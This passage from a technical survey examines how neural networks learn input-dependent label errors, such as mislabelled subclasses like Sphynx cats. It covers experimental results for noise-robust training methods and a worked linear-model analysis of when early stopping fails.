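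Methods based on early learning gained almost nothing. ELR+, which builds on the work of Liu and colleagues, reached 69.55% at the 20% rate. Mixup, a general training technique that blends pairs of images and is already part of ELR+, reached 69.37% on its own. DivideMix, a widely used method that separates examples by their loss, reached 70.27%, but at the end of training it had avoided the wrong labels in only three of the 20 classes.

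Better features did not help either. Bai and colleagues pretrained networks on the same images without labels, then trained them with 18% of the labels wrong. The pretrained networks learned the correct labels faster than networks starting from scratch, but they also learned the wrong ones faster, and the gap between the two narrowed. Networks pretrained with the better of the two methods learned the errors faster. This makes sense if good features place all the whales together, because a few updates are then enough to label the whole group, correctly or not. Zhu and colleagues had good results with pretrained features on CIFAR-10N, but in that dataset the correct label is probably the most common one for most kinds of image.

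All of these errors are synthetic, and a researcher chose the subclasses. Bai and colleagues looked for real examples in Clothing1M, where part of the data has both noisy and corrected labels. They plotted the photographs so that those with similar network features lay close together, and picked out clusters with mostly wrong labels. One consisted of T-shirts for sleeping in, which the websites had labelled "Underwear". Others contained leather jackets and down vests. Each was a recognisable subclass that resembled the class named by its wrong label. Bai and colleagues did not count the photographs in such clusters. Judging by the 22% derived above from the figures of Chen and colleagues, the number could be large on this dataset, but its labels come from text on shopping sites, which may be a much less reliable source than a careful annotator.

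### Mislabelled easy examples

Relabelling a whole subclass guarantees that its errors are consistent. Yuan and colleagues instead studied which errors a network learns early when the errors are not assigned by subclass. They gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images synthetic input-dependent errors, which made 20,000 labels wrong and left 30,000 correct. They counted a label, correct or not, as learned once the network had predicted it in two consecutive epochs.

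Yuan and colleagues then sorted the wrong labels by when the network had learned them and divided them into five groups of 4,000. They trained a new network from scratch on each group combined with the same 30,000 correctly labelled images, so every training set had a noise rate of about 12%. The network trained with the earliest-learned errors had the lowest test accuracy, and accuracy rose with each later group. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. They call the early-learned errors *mislabelled easy examples*.

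To test whether the learning order was an accident of the first network's training, another network was pretrained on only the 30,000 correct examples before each group of errors was added. It also learned the first group fastest, even though it had already learned the true classes well. These errors are therefore easy to learn largely because of the images and their labels.

In a separate run with 20% of labels wrong, 53.8% of the mislabelled easy examples were closer in the network's feature space, early in training, to the centre of the class they were wrongly labelled as than to the centre of their true class. The figure for the other mislabelled images was 5.4%. One easy example is an image of an airplane above a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship".

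The distances describe these examples better than they explain them, because Yuan and colleagues selected the easy examples by whether the early network already predicted their wrong labels. Those predictions depend on the same features used to measure the distances, so a large share of the easy examples was almost bound to lie near the wrong class. The experiment with five groups is stronger evidence because it trained new networks. It suggests that a network applies the errors it can learn quickly to new images, while errors it has to memorize one image at a time have less effect on its other predictions.

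Sample selection keeps the examples that a network learns early. Yuan and colleagues used learning time to select 60% of the images from a training set in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Among the selected images, 4.57% of labels were wrong under symmetric noise, compared with 12.52% under synthetic input-dependent noise. Selection still removed most of the errors, but harmful errors were overrepresented among those that remained.

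Selection can also discard correct labels. *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (Yi, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studied web label errors in datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others. A network learns a rare class slowly, so even correctly labelled examples of that class have a high loss. In a small hedgehog class, a real hedgehog and a porcupine labelled "hedgehog" can have similarly high losses, so a rule that discards high-loss examples may remove much of the class along with its errors.

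### Labels for damaged images

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* varies the cause of label errors, whereas most of these experiments vary how many labels are wrong. It damages clean images in known ways, such as fog, blur or low contrast, then has four different networks label them. Each image gets the label chosen by one network picked at random. For instance, a 4 whose open top is obscured by blotches of noise may be labelled a 9. The benchmark has 90 settings across CIFAR-10, MNIST and a table of census-style records, but the training experiments use only CIFAR-10. The errors are synthetic because no person labelled the damaged images.

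At noise rates up to about 20%, training methods performed much as they did on an older benchmark, in which imperfect networks labelled undamaged images. Large differences appeared at higher rates. The accuracies below are for networks trained on the original, undamaged images with the faulty labels.

| Source of the faulty labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
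| Older benchmark, undamaged images | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Heavy pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% |

Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, helped on the older benchmark but was 16 to 19 percentage points worse than using every label on the labels from damaged images. With random pixel noise, 50.8% of the training labels were correct. Ordinary training reached 60.6% accuracy, so some of the benefit of averaging over many errors survived, while co-teaching's accuracy was below 50.8%.

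The likely cause is that the errors were concentrated in a few classes. The labelling networks tended to label images with pixel noise "frog", which raised that class's share of the labels by 22 percentage points. Only 24.1% of the images labelled "frog" were frogs. On the older benchmark, the largest increase for any class was 8 points. The paper also proposes that the wrong labels are easy to learn because they fit the damaged images. That can't be the whole explanation, because co-teaching did about as badly with labels from the pixel-noise images when it trained on the undamaged versions, which the wrong "frog" labels no longer fit.

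It is unclear how far this applies to human annotators. The paper compares its label distributions with CIFAR-10H, which records how often people chose each class for an image. Mild fog, frost and changes in brightness gave the distributions closest to the human ones. The severe settings in the table were much further away, but the older benchmark at 47.8% noise was further still, and co-teaching helped there, so a poor match with human labels doesn't explain the failures. People might label badly damaged images in their own consistent ways, but CIFAR-10H contains no such images, so it can't test this.

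## What gradient descent learns first when errors depend on the input

In the experiments, networks learned some errors almost at once, such as the wrong label for airplanes on the ground, and others only after many epochs. Linear models behave similarly, and they are simple enough that we can calculate the timing exactly. The timing depends mainly on whether the mislabelled inputs share a feature, how strong that feature is and how often it occurs.

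### Three parts of a noisy label

Code the labels as +1 and −1, and write $y$ for the true label of an input $x$ and $\tilde y$ for its noisy label. The noisy label is then a sum of three parts:

$$\tilde y = c(x)+s(x)+\xi,\qquad c(x)=E[y\mid x],\qquad s(x)=E[\tilde y-y\mid x].$$

The *clean signal* $c(x)$ is +1 for an unambiguous cat and −1 for an unambiguous dog. The *systematic part* $s(x)$ is the average error at $x$. The *remainder* $\xi$ is the rest of the error, which averages to zero at every input.

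Suppose cats are coded as +1 and dogs as −1, and annotators label 80% of Sphynx cat photographs "dog". Each flip changes a label by −2, so the average change is $s(x)=-1.6$. Since $c(x)=1$, the average noisy label is $c(x)+s(x)=1-1.6=-0.6$, which is the noisy posterior rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The remainder, the difference between a photograph's label and this average, is −0.4 if the label is "dog" and +1.6 if it is "cat".

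Random errors also have a systematic part. If every label flips with probability $r$, then $s(x)=-2r\,c(x)$, and $c(x)+s(x)$ is the usual $(1-2r)\,c(x)$. For an unambiguous input, $s(x)$ is larger in magnitude than $c(x)$ only when the flip rate exceeds one half.

### How fast a model fits each part

Take a linear model $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ that starts at $\theta=0$ and minimises half the mean squared error. Gradient flow is gradient descent with very small steps, and time $t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Collect the predictions for all $n$ training inputs in a vector $\mathbf f$ and their noisy labels in a vector $\tilde{\mathbf y}$. Then

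$$\frac{d\mathbf f}{dt}=-\frac1n K(\mathbf f-\tilde{\mathbf y}),\qquad K_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j.$$

A kernel model follows the same equation, with a different measure of similarity in $K$. A very wide network in the lazy regime also follows it, with gradient directions in place of the inputs.

The matrix $K/n$ has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_k$. Each is a pattern of scores across the training set, such as "high for cats, low for dogs", and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is large if many inputs share the pattern strongly. Along each eigenvector the equation has a simple solution:

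$$u_k\cdot\mathbf f(t)=\big(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\big)\big(u_k\cdot\mathbf c+u_k\cdot\mathbf s+u_k\cdot\boldsymbol\xi\big).$$

The speed $\lambda_k$ depends only on the inputs, so along any one direction the model fits the clean signal, the systematic part and the remainder equally fast. Early learning happens when the clean signal lies mostly along fast directions and the errors mostly along slow ones.

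That is usually true of the remainder. Take a fixed feature with an average square of 1, and suppose 20% of labels flip independently. The remainder's average contribution along that feature has a standard deviation of $0.8/\sqrt n$, which is 0.08 with 100 examples and 0.008 with 10,000. The remainder as a whole does not shrink, but it spreads over all $n$ directions, most of which have tiny eigenvalues, and the model fits it there much later, one wrong label at a time. The contribution of $s(x)$ along the same feature approaches a fixed value as $n$ grows, instead of shrinking.

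A model learns consistent label errors early only if they follow a feature that it also learns early. Suppose an annotator would mislabel a given photograph the same way every time, but the mistakes on different photographs have nothing in common. Then $s(x)$ contains the whole error, with no remainder, but it has almost no component along the fast directions, so the model fits it about as late as random noise.

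The averaging argument extends to nonlinear models during the first pass through the data. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, give a fraction $\gamma$ of the examples a label by fair coin toss and leave the rest correct. Because training has not yet reused any example, each step follows, on average, the gradient of

$$(1-\gamma)\,E\big[\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[\tfrac12 f(x)^2\big].$$

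The coin tosses only pull the outputs towards zero, much as a regularizer does. This argument requires the tosses to average zero at every input. If the corrupted labels averaged $h(x)$ instead, the second term would be $\tfrac12(f(x)-h(x))^2$, up to a constant, and would pull the outputs towards the annotators' mistake from the start of training.

The expression above is smallest at $f(x)=(1-\gamma)\,y$, where the loss on clean labels is $\gamma^2/2$, or 0.08 when $\gamma=0.4$. The theorem that Xu and colleagues build on this expression, that the clean loss falls towards zero as the amount of data grows, is therefore too strong. The output at the minimum still has the correct sign, so the qualitative conclusion that the model learns the clean labels first still holds.

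### A worked example

The following calculation shows how the three parts compete. A training set has 900 ordinary cats at the point $(1,0)$, 100 Sphynxes at $(1,m)$ and 1,000 dogs at $(-1,0)$. The first coordinate separates cats from dogs. The second is the strength, $m$, of a feature that only the Sphynxes have, perhaps hairlessness. Annotators label 80 of the 1,000 cats "dog", so 4% of all labels are wrong.

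If the errors are spread evenly across the cats, 72 are on ordinary cats and 8 on Sphynxes. The score for a Sphynx rises from zero and eventually settles at 0.84. It never turns negative for any value of $m$, so the model classifies Sphynxes as cats throughout training.

Now all 80 errors fall on the Sphynxes, leaving 20 Sphynxes correctly labelled. A positive score means "cat". For any $m$, the score for an ordinary cat approaches 1 and the score for a Sphynx approaches −0.6, but $m$ changes how they approach these values.

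| Time $t$ | Ordinary cat, $m=1$ | Sphynx, $m=1$ | Ordinary cat, $m=4$ | Sphynx, $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.98 | −0.52 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 30 | 0.98 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.60 |

With $m=1$, the model classifies Sphynxes as cats until $t\approx20.2$. The two eigenvalues are 1.00 and 0.05, so it learns the difference between cats and dogs about twenty times as fast as it learns the exception for Sphynxes. Stopping training between about $t=3$ and $t=15$ gives a model that fits ordinary cats and dogs well and still classifies the Sphynxes correctly, although 80% of their labels are wrong.

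With $m=4$, the eigenvalues are 1.12 and 0.68, so the learning speeds differ little. The Sphynx score never gets above 0.10 and turns negative at $t\approx1.28$, when the score for ordinary cats has reached only 0.68. Stopping at $t=0.5$ would still classify all three groups correctly, but only because every Sphynx sits at exactly the same point. With any real variation among the photographs, a score of 0.10 would leave many of them misclassified, and a dataset with harder distinctions to learn would need much more training than $t=0.5$ allows.

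The initial speed of the Sphynx score shows when the window disappears completely:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,f(\text{Sphynx})\Big|_{t=0}=0.92-0.03\,m^2.$$

The 0.92 comes from the cat-or-dog feature, for which 1,920 of the 2,000 labels are correct and 80 are wrong. The 0.03 comes from the Sphynxes' own feature, for which 80 labels are "dog" and 20 are "cat". When $m$ exceeds about 5.5, the expression is negative, and the model classifies Sphynxes as dogs from the first step onward.

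The same 80 errors, an overall noise rate of 4%, can have three different effects depending on how they relate to the input. If they are scattered, they slightly weaken the signal. If they consistently follow a weak feature, the model learns them late, and early stopping can help. If they consistently follow a strong feature, the model learns them along with the rest of the task, so early stopping doesn't help.

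The group's share of the data matters as well as its distinctiveness. If Sphynxes made up 1% of the data instead of 5%, with 80% of their labels still wrong, $m$ would have to exceed about 12.8 to close the window completely. But collecting ten times as many photographs in the original proportions would not change any number in the table.

In this model, the pretraining that made networks learn subclass errors faster in Bai and colleagues' experiments acts like a larger $m$.

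### Where early stopping leads with unlimited data

The window in this example depends on timing. A theorem about neural networks suggests that with enough data, the usual reasons for stopping training early are no longer reasons to stop within that window.

*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer, using the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The result is unusually general because the inputs need only be bounded and the probability of each label can depend on the input in any way. As the amount of data, the width and the training time grow together, the network's predicted probabilities converge to the true probabilities of the labels.

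"True" here refers to the labels in the training distribution. If they come from annotators, the network converges to the noisy posterior. Ji and colleagues also relate the loss to the predictions by the inequality

$$2\,E\big[(\hat p(x)-\tilde p(x))^2\big]\le\text{excess logistic loss},$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted probability and $\tilde p(x)$ the noisy posterior. Suppose the excess loss is 0.005. The typical gap between the two is then at most 0.05. Even if the whole gap fell on identical Sphynx photographs that make up 5% of the data, it would be at most 0.22 for them. With 80% of them labelled "dog", their noisy posterior for "cat" is 0.2, so the network would predict at most 0.42 and call them dogs.

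In this theorem, early stopping prevents the network from fitting the remainder but not from learning the systematic part. The number of training steps is $n^{1-\zeta}/8$ for a chosen constant $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, so it grows with the number of examples $n$. With more data, the remainder does less harm, and training longer helps the network learn weaker features. In the worked example, however, the window for Sphynxes closes at the same time regardless of the amount of data. With enough data, a stopping rule that is ideal for random noise will therefore train the model past that window.

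Consistent errors can even reduce the width the theorem requires, which falls sharply when some simple model predicts the training labels almost perfectly. If annotators label every Sphynx "dog", those labels contain no randomness, and such a model may well exist, but it would reproduce the annotators' errors.

We can infer little about networks of ordinary size from these guarantees. In the general case with 10,000 examples and $\zeta=\tfrac12$, the theorem requires a hidden layer of about $5\times10^{26}$ units. Ji and colleagues also point out that training in their analysis stops before the network begins to learn new features. The result is best read as describing what the training objective rewards in the long run.

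### Rare and frequent inputs

More copies of an input help a learner average out random errors, so common inputs might seem safe and rare ones at risk. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Yang Liu, 2021) analyses an input that occurs $l$ times in a training set of $n$, each time with an independently drawn noisy label. The copies can stand for similar images, such as ten photographs of similar cats. A model that has memorized the labels predicts each class as often as it appears among those $l$ labels.

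The damage from memorizing an input is at least of order $l^2/n^2$ times the noise rate at that input, apart from a factor for how common inputs of that frequency are. Frequent inputs therefore matter most. According to Liu, they are also the easiest to fix if a method corrects for known flip rates.

Suppose both classes flip at the same rate $e<\tfrac12$, and a share $q$ of the $l$ labels is correct. Correcting the loss is equivalent to replacing $q$ with

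$$\frac{q-e}{1-2e},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. This pushes the prediction further towards whichever label is in the majority. With $e=0.3$ and four of five labels correct, $q=0.8$ becomes 1. With only two of five correct, $q=0.4$ becomes 0.25, so the correction makes a bad prediction worse. At this error rate, wrong labels outnumber correct ones for 16% of inputs that appear five times, but for fewer than 2% of those that appear 25 times. Liu proves general bounds of this kind and concludes that existing methods can fail for rare inputs with substantial probability. He finds this especially worrying when the rare examples come from a historically disadvantaged group.

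Frequent inputs lose their advantage when the errors are consistent, because each extra copy makes the wrong label more likely to have the majority. If 80% of Sphynx labels are wrong, the wrong label has the majority in 94% of groups of five labels and in over 99.9% of groups of 25. The assumption of independent draws also fails when annotators share a gap in their knowledge.

Liu also states the result for unequal flip rates, but the proof substitutes one flip rate for the other, which is valid only if they are equal. For the Sphynx they are not, since the rate is 0.8 for cats and perhaps zero for dogs. With these rates, the correct formula divides $q$ by 0.2, so one correct label in five is enough to restore "cat". A method would need to know the flip rates for Sphynxes in particular, and it cannot learn them from the noisy labels.

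### Competing features

Work on *spurious correlations* deals with a closely related problem. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. The labels are correct, but a network can predict most of them from the background, and it then misclassifies the few birds in unusual surroundings. Researchers call the bird the *core* feature and the background the *spurious* one.

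Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculate which feature a very wide network learns first. The core feature always agrees with the label and has strength $\beta^c$. The spurious feature agrees with it for a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples and has strength $\beta^s$. At the start of training, the core feature moves the score towards the correct label at speed $\beta^c/2$, and the spurious one moves it towards the background's usual label at speed $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)/2$. If

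$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

the network, averaged over random starting weights, initially misclassifies every bird in unusual surroundings.

The theorem isn't about label errors, but it applies to them with the roles reversed. Suppose annotators tell cats from dogs entirely by their whiskers. Whiskers then agree with every training label, which makes them the "core" feature. The true class agrees with the labels only for a fraction $1-r$, where $r$ is the noise rate, so it plays the part of the background. Misclassifying the minority now means predicting the true class of the mislabelled animals. The network does this at first if

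$$\beta^{\text{true}}(1-2r)>\beta^{\text{cue}},$$

where the cue is whatever the annotators went by. With 10% of labels wrong, the features of the true class must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the cue. With 40% wrong, they must be more than five times as strong. On this reading, early learning and reliance on backgrounds are the same tendency to learn a strong feature first, even if another feature predicts the labels better. It helps when the strong feature is the true class and hurts when it is the background.

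Fazla and Hashemi also allow the two strengths to vary between examples. Under their condition with the roles reversed, a network should learn some wrong labels immediately and others late, even within the same class. This fits Yuan and colleagues' mislabelled easy examples, such as the airplane over the sea, though nobody has measured the strengths for those images.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. A complicated rule on some positions always gives the label, and a simpler rule on other positions gives it for a fraction $\lambda$ of strings. Once a network has learned the simple rule, the gradient towards the complicated one falls to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of the value it would have if the simple rule were unrelated to the labels. For $\lambda=0.9$, this factor is 0.36.

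For label errors, the simple rule is the true class and the complicated one is the annotators' actual practice, including its exceptions. If 20% of labels are wrong, learning the true class slows the learning of the exceptions to 64% of that speed. If 1% are wrong, the figure is 4%. Rare exceptions therefore leave a longer window before the network learns them, as in the worked example. But even at $\lambda=0.99$, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the complicated rule perfectly when they had unlimited data. By the same reasoning, a network would still learn a consistent mistake on 1% of inputs, only later.

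The early-learning window also requires a clear gap in difficulty between the rules being learned. Qiu and colleagues tested this with two families of rules. With parity rules, which multiply all the relevant positions together, the networks learned the simple rule well before the complicated one. With "staircase" rules, which can be learned a piece at a time, they learned both together. Several methods for spurious correlations stop a network early and treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority group. With the staircase rules, these examples overlapped poorly with the true minority, scoring less than 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Sample selection has the same problem with noisy labels. If a network learns the true class and the annotators' exceptions together, its disagreements with the labels never single out the errors.

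The order of learning can even reverse. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear classifier trained on two groups of inputs, each with its own rule for assigning labels, and solves the training dynamics exactly for inputs of very high dimension. In one setting, group membership alone predicts 90% of the labels. The classifier first aligns with the difference between the groups, then turns away from it towards the exact rule. With the paper's parameters, the first process is about 160 times as fast as the second. If group membership is the true class and the exact rule describes how annotators assign labels, this is the familiar sequence in which the classifier learns the true classes first and the annotators' errors much later.

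In another setting, both groups have the same centre but follow slightly different rules. The classifier at first improves fastest on the group whose inputs vary more, even if that group is smaller. Later it favours the other group if that one is large enough. Jain and colleagues find this reversal across much of the parameter range they examined. If annotators followed a mistaken rule for the small, varied group, the classifier would lean towards the mistaken rule early and the correct rule late, so stopping early would make matters worse. This is an inference from their model, which has no label errors, but it shows that early stopping isn't automatically the cautious choice.

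### What carries over to deep networks

None of these theorems covers a deep network that learns its own features from labels with input-dependent errors. The exponential formula is exact for linear and kernel models with squared loss, and a good approximation for very wide networks that stay close to their starting weights. Fazla and Hashemi's result also assumes that separate sets of weights handle the two features, and it guarantees the ordering only for some initial period of unknown length. Qiu and colleagues make separate assumptions at the start of each phase of training and say they have no end-to-end proof.

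*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* covers a network whose features change, but its label flips depend only on the class. If the Sphynxes had their own signal vector in its model, that vector's coefficient would presumably grow towards "dog", at a speed set by the vector's squared length and the surplus of wrong labels. That would reproduce the three cases above, but it remains a conjecture.

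The experimental support is better than the theoretical support. Fazla and Hashemi trained a 50-layer network on Waterbirds and checked its response to birds and backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, the response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird. Jain and colleagues reproduced their main effects in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA. These experiments used correct labels. The closest direct test with wrong labels is the grounded airplanes, where the network behaved as the strong-feature case predicts.

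The linear model probably understates the danger by keeping $m$ fixed. A deep network that begins to tell Sphynxes from other cats can strengthen that feature as it trains, which would close the window sooner. It is also hard to tell in advance which case applies. The eigenvalues can be computed from the inputs alone, and they show which groups a model will learn quickly, but not which of those groups have the wrong labels.

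## Methods for input-dependent errors and the extra information each needs

The noisy labels alone are not enough to identify which groups of inputs are mislabelled, because World A and World B produce the same training sets. A method that corrects such errors therefore needs extra information. Most methods assume something about how networks train or how annotators make mistakes. The alternative is to pay for some correct labels.

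### Relying on early predictions

Liu and colleagues turned their theory into a training method called *early-learning regularization*, which holds a network close to its own earlier predictions. For each training example $i$ it keeps a target $t_i$, a running average of the probabilities $p_i$ that the network has predicted so far:

$$t_i\leftarrow\beta\,t_i+(1-\beta)\,p_i,\qquad 0\le\beta<1.$$

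It then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1-p_i\cdot t_i\big).$$

The product $p_i\cdot t_i$ approaches 1 when the prediction and the target put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm is then strongly negative, so the network lowers its loss by keeping its predictions close to its past ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term in the loss.

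With two classes, the extra term changes the residual $f(x)-\tilde y$ in the gradient step. If the target has caught up with the prediction, the new residual is

$$f(x)-\tilde y+\lambda\big(\tfrac12-f(x)\big).$$

Take $\lambda=2$ and let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of "cat". A negative residual pushes the network towards "cat" and a positive one towards "dog".

| Photograph and its label | $f(x)$ | Ordinary residual | With the extra term |
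|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby, "cat" | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Tabby, "dog" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sphynx, "cat" | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Sphynx, "dog" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For the tabbies, the method works as intended. Correct labels keep a strong influence after the network has learned them, and wrong labels lose most of theirs. For the Sphynxes, the network learned the annotators' mistake early, so the targets contain that mistake and the method suppresses the correct labels. Liu and colleagues state that the method assumes the targets do not overfit the noisy labels at the beginning of training.

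The gains are large when the assumption holds. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the method raised test accuracy from 81.88% to 89.15% for random flips and from 80.11% to 90.12% for class-conditional errors. On the mislabelled subclasses of CIFAR-100, however, the extended version, ELR+, gained only about one point over ordinary training. The method should do better when a mislabelled group differs from its true class only by a weak feature, because the network then predicts the true class for a while and the targets can record that prediction.

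Small-loss sample selection depends on the same early predictions. If the network already classifies Sphynxes as dogs, selection keeps the Sphynxes labelled "dog", which have a low loss, and discards those labelled "cat", which have a high loss. Bai and colleagues found this in a Clothing1M cluster of leather jackets for which they had corrected labels. The websites had mislabelled 313 jackets and correctly labelled 23. Selection with an early-stopped network discarded the 23, which raised the cluster's noise rate from 93% to nearly 100%.

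Bai and colleagues also varied the share of each CIFAR-100 subclass that they mislabelled, from none to all. Early stopping worked in every class when the share was small, but the network memorized many more of the wrong labels once the share passed one half, which is roughly where correct labels stop being the local majority. The network also separated errors more easily in uniform classes such as trees than in varied ones such as insects.

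Even a perfect selector would not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that when errors depend on the input, the correctly labelled examples may not cover every kind of input. If annotators label every airplane on the ground as an automobile, removing all the wrong labels leaves no examples of airplanes on the ground. Random errors don't create this gap, because some correct examples of every common kind survive.

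### Using the rest of training

Chen and colleagues' method SEAL ("self-evolution average label") uses the fluctuations in a network's predictions before the network memorizes a wrong label. SEAL trains a network until it fits the noisy labels, averages the network's predictions for each image over all epochs, and trains a new network with the averages as labels. Chen and colleagues ran ten such rounds on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. SEAL doesn't require choosing a stopping time, which is an advantage when the network memorizes different images at very different times.

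Chen and colleagues justify the averaging with a rough model of the prediction for image $i$ at epoch $t$:

$$p_i^{(t)}=\alpha_t\,\omega_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde y_i.$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the training label written as a probability vector, $\alpha_t$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\omega_t$ is a random prediction whose average is the true distribution of labels for that image. If $\alpha_t$ averages 0.3 over training, the wrong label has 70% of the weight after one round and 49% after a second round with the same average, so in a two-class problem the true class then has more weight.

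Chen and colleagues tested SEAL on their synthetic input-dependent errors at a noise rate of 40%, where it raised test accuracy from 65.83% to 80.73% on MNIST and from 75.68% to 82.98% on CIFAR-10. The gain on Clothing1M was smaller, from 69.07% to 70.63%, and for those experiments they used 14,000 correctly labeled images to choose between versions of the model.

SEAL's weak point is its assumption that $\omega_t$ averages to the true label. For the Sphynx photographs, it would average to something close to "dog". The same averaging that corrects a mislabelled tabby would then leave the wrong Sphynx labels in place and gradually replace the few correct ones.

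*Early Cutting*, the method of Yuan and colleagues, uses a later network to check the examples that an earlier one learned quickly. It first keeps the examples whose training labels the network predicted earliest, counting a label as learned after three consecutive epochs of agreement. It then takes the earliest-learned two thirds of these and runs them through the network as it stands when overfitting begins. An example goes if it meets all of these conditions:

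- its loss is in the top 10%;
- the network's confidence in its own prediction is in the top 20%;
- the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the image is in the bottom 20%.

High loss together with high confidence means the later network assigns high probability to a class other than the given label. The procedure runs three times before the final training. It also requires an estimate of the overall noise rate, which determines how many examples to keep. With 40% of labels wrong, each round keeps about 84% of the remaining examples, which leaves 60% after three rounds.

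In one test with synthetic input-dependent errors, the check removed 300 images, of which 91% had wrong labels. Those mislabelled images were fewer than a tenth of the errors in the selected set, but removing the 300 images raised test accuracy from 83.12% to 84.31%. This fits Yuan and colleagues' earlier finding that the errors a network learns first do the most harm. The complete method reached 90.78% on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, against 82.82% for ordinary training and 89.73% for the best competing method. Only part of that gain comes from the check, since the complete method also trains two networks on each other's predictions and averages their weights over time.

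The loss condition is the most important of the three. When Yuan and colleagues dropped it and kept the other two, accuracy fell to 82.36%, below the result with no check. Early Cutting therefore helps only if the later network predicts a different class from the wrong label. A network that has learned to classify Sphynxes as dogs assigns that label a higher probability as training continues, so the mislabelled Sphynxes have a low loss and pass the check. This failure follows directly from the rule, though Yuan and colleagues tested only other kinds of errors.

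### Clustering what a trained network has learned

*NoiseCluster* avoids the network's predictions and uses its internal features instead, which still separated the mislabelled subclasses in Bai and colleagues' experiments. It has five steps:

1. Train on the noisy labels well past the usual stopping point, for 80 epochs in the CIFAR-100 experiments.
2. Take the features from the layer before the output and compress them to two dimensions.
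3. Within each labelled class, group the images with a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. Treat the largest group as correctly labelled and the others as suspect.
4. Measure the distance from each suspect group to the nearby images of every class, averaging the 20 shortest distances. Give the whole group the label of the closest class.
5. Continue training on the corrected labels.

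Suppose the images labelled "dog" include 1,000 dogs and 180 Sphynxes. If the dogs form one large cluster and the Sphynxes a small one nearby, the method marks the Sphynxes as suspect. If the Sphynxes' features are also closer to those of the cats than to those of the dogs, it relabels all 180 at once.

The results below are test accuracies on the CIFAR-100 data with one mislabelled subclass per class. That subclass is partly mislabelled at 12% noise and entirely mislabelled at 20%. CDR, the strongest earlier method in this comparison at both rates, restricts how a network's less important parameters are updated and requires the noise rate as an input.

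| Method | 12% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.42% | 65.23% |
| CDR | 72.61% | 67.00% |
| NoiseCluster, discarding suspect groups | 78.68% | 71.42% |
| NoiseCluster, relabelling suspect groups | 80.20% | 72.67% |

Most of the gain comes from finding the suspect groups, and relabelling them adds little more than a percentage point. Once whales labelled "fish" are removed from the training set, the network can classify whales by their resemblance to dolphins and seals. The results also depend on when the features are taken. Bai and colleagues got poor results with features from epoch 20, steady results between epochs 50 and 100, and slightly worse ones by epoch 200. On Clothing1M, the method reached 75.51% accuracy, compared with 69.21% for ordinary training and 74.81% for ELR+.

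NoiseCluster replaces the assumption that early predictions are correct with two others. One is that the largest cluster in each labelled class has the right label. Suppose the images labelled "dog" consist of 300 retrievers, 250 poodles, 200 terriers and 400 Sphynx cats, each in its own cluster. The method would accept the cats as the true dogs and treat the three dog breeds as suspect. Bai and colleagues don't report testing such a case, but nothing in the method would prevent the mistake.

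The other assumption is that an image's true class can be inferred from the images it resembles, which would hold in World A but not in World B. NoiseCluster can also miss a mislabelled group. Bai and colleagues say its main limitation is that wrongly and correctly labelled images form a single cluster when they look alike. Their settings also require at least 100 images in a dense region, so a subclass with 50 images could not form its own cluster.

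### Modelling the annotators' errors

A different approach is to estimate how often annotators make each mistake and correct for it. With two classes, the noisy posterior at an input is one number that depends on three unknowns: the clean probability $p(x)$ and the flip rates $a(x)$ and $b(x)$. Identifying all three therefore requires an assumption that connects different inputs.

The class-conditional model makes the strongest such assumption, that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every input. When $a+b<1$, an input that is certainly positive has the highest possible noisy posterior, $1-a$, and one that is certainly negative has the lowest, $b$. If the data include both kinds of input, the highest and lowest noisy posteriors therefore give $a$ and $b$. But if annotators mislabel 5% of ordinary cats, 85% of Sphynxes and no dogs, this procedure gives $a=0.05$ and $b=0$. For a Sphynx, the model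 converts the noisy posterior of 0.15 to a clean probability of $0.15/0.95\approx0.16$, so the corrected classifier still calls it a dog.

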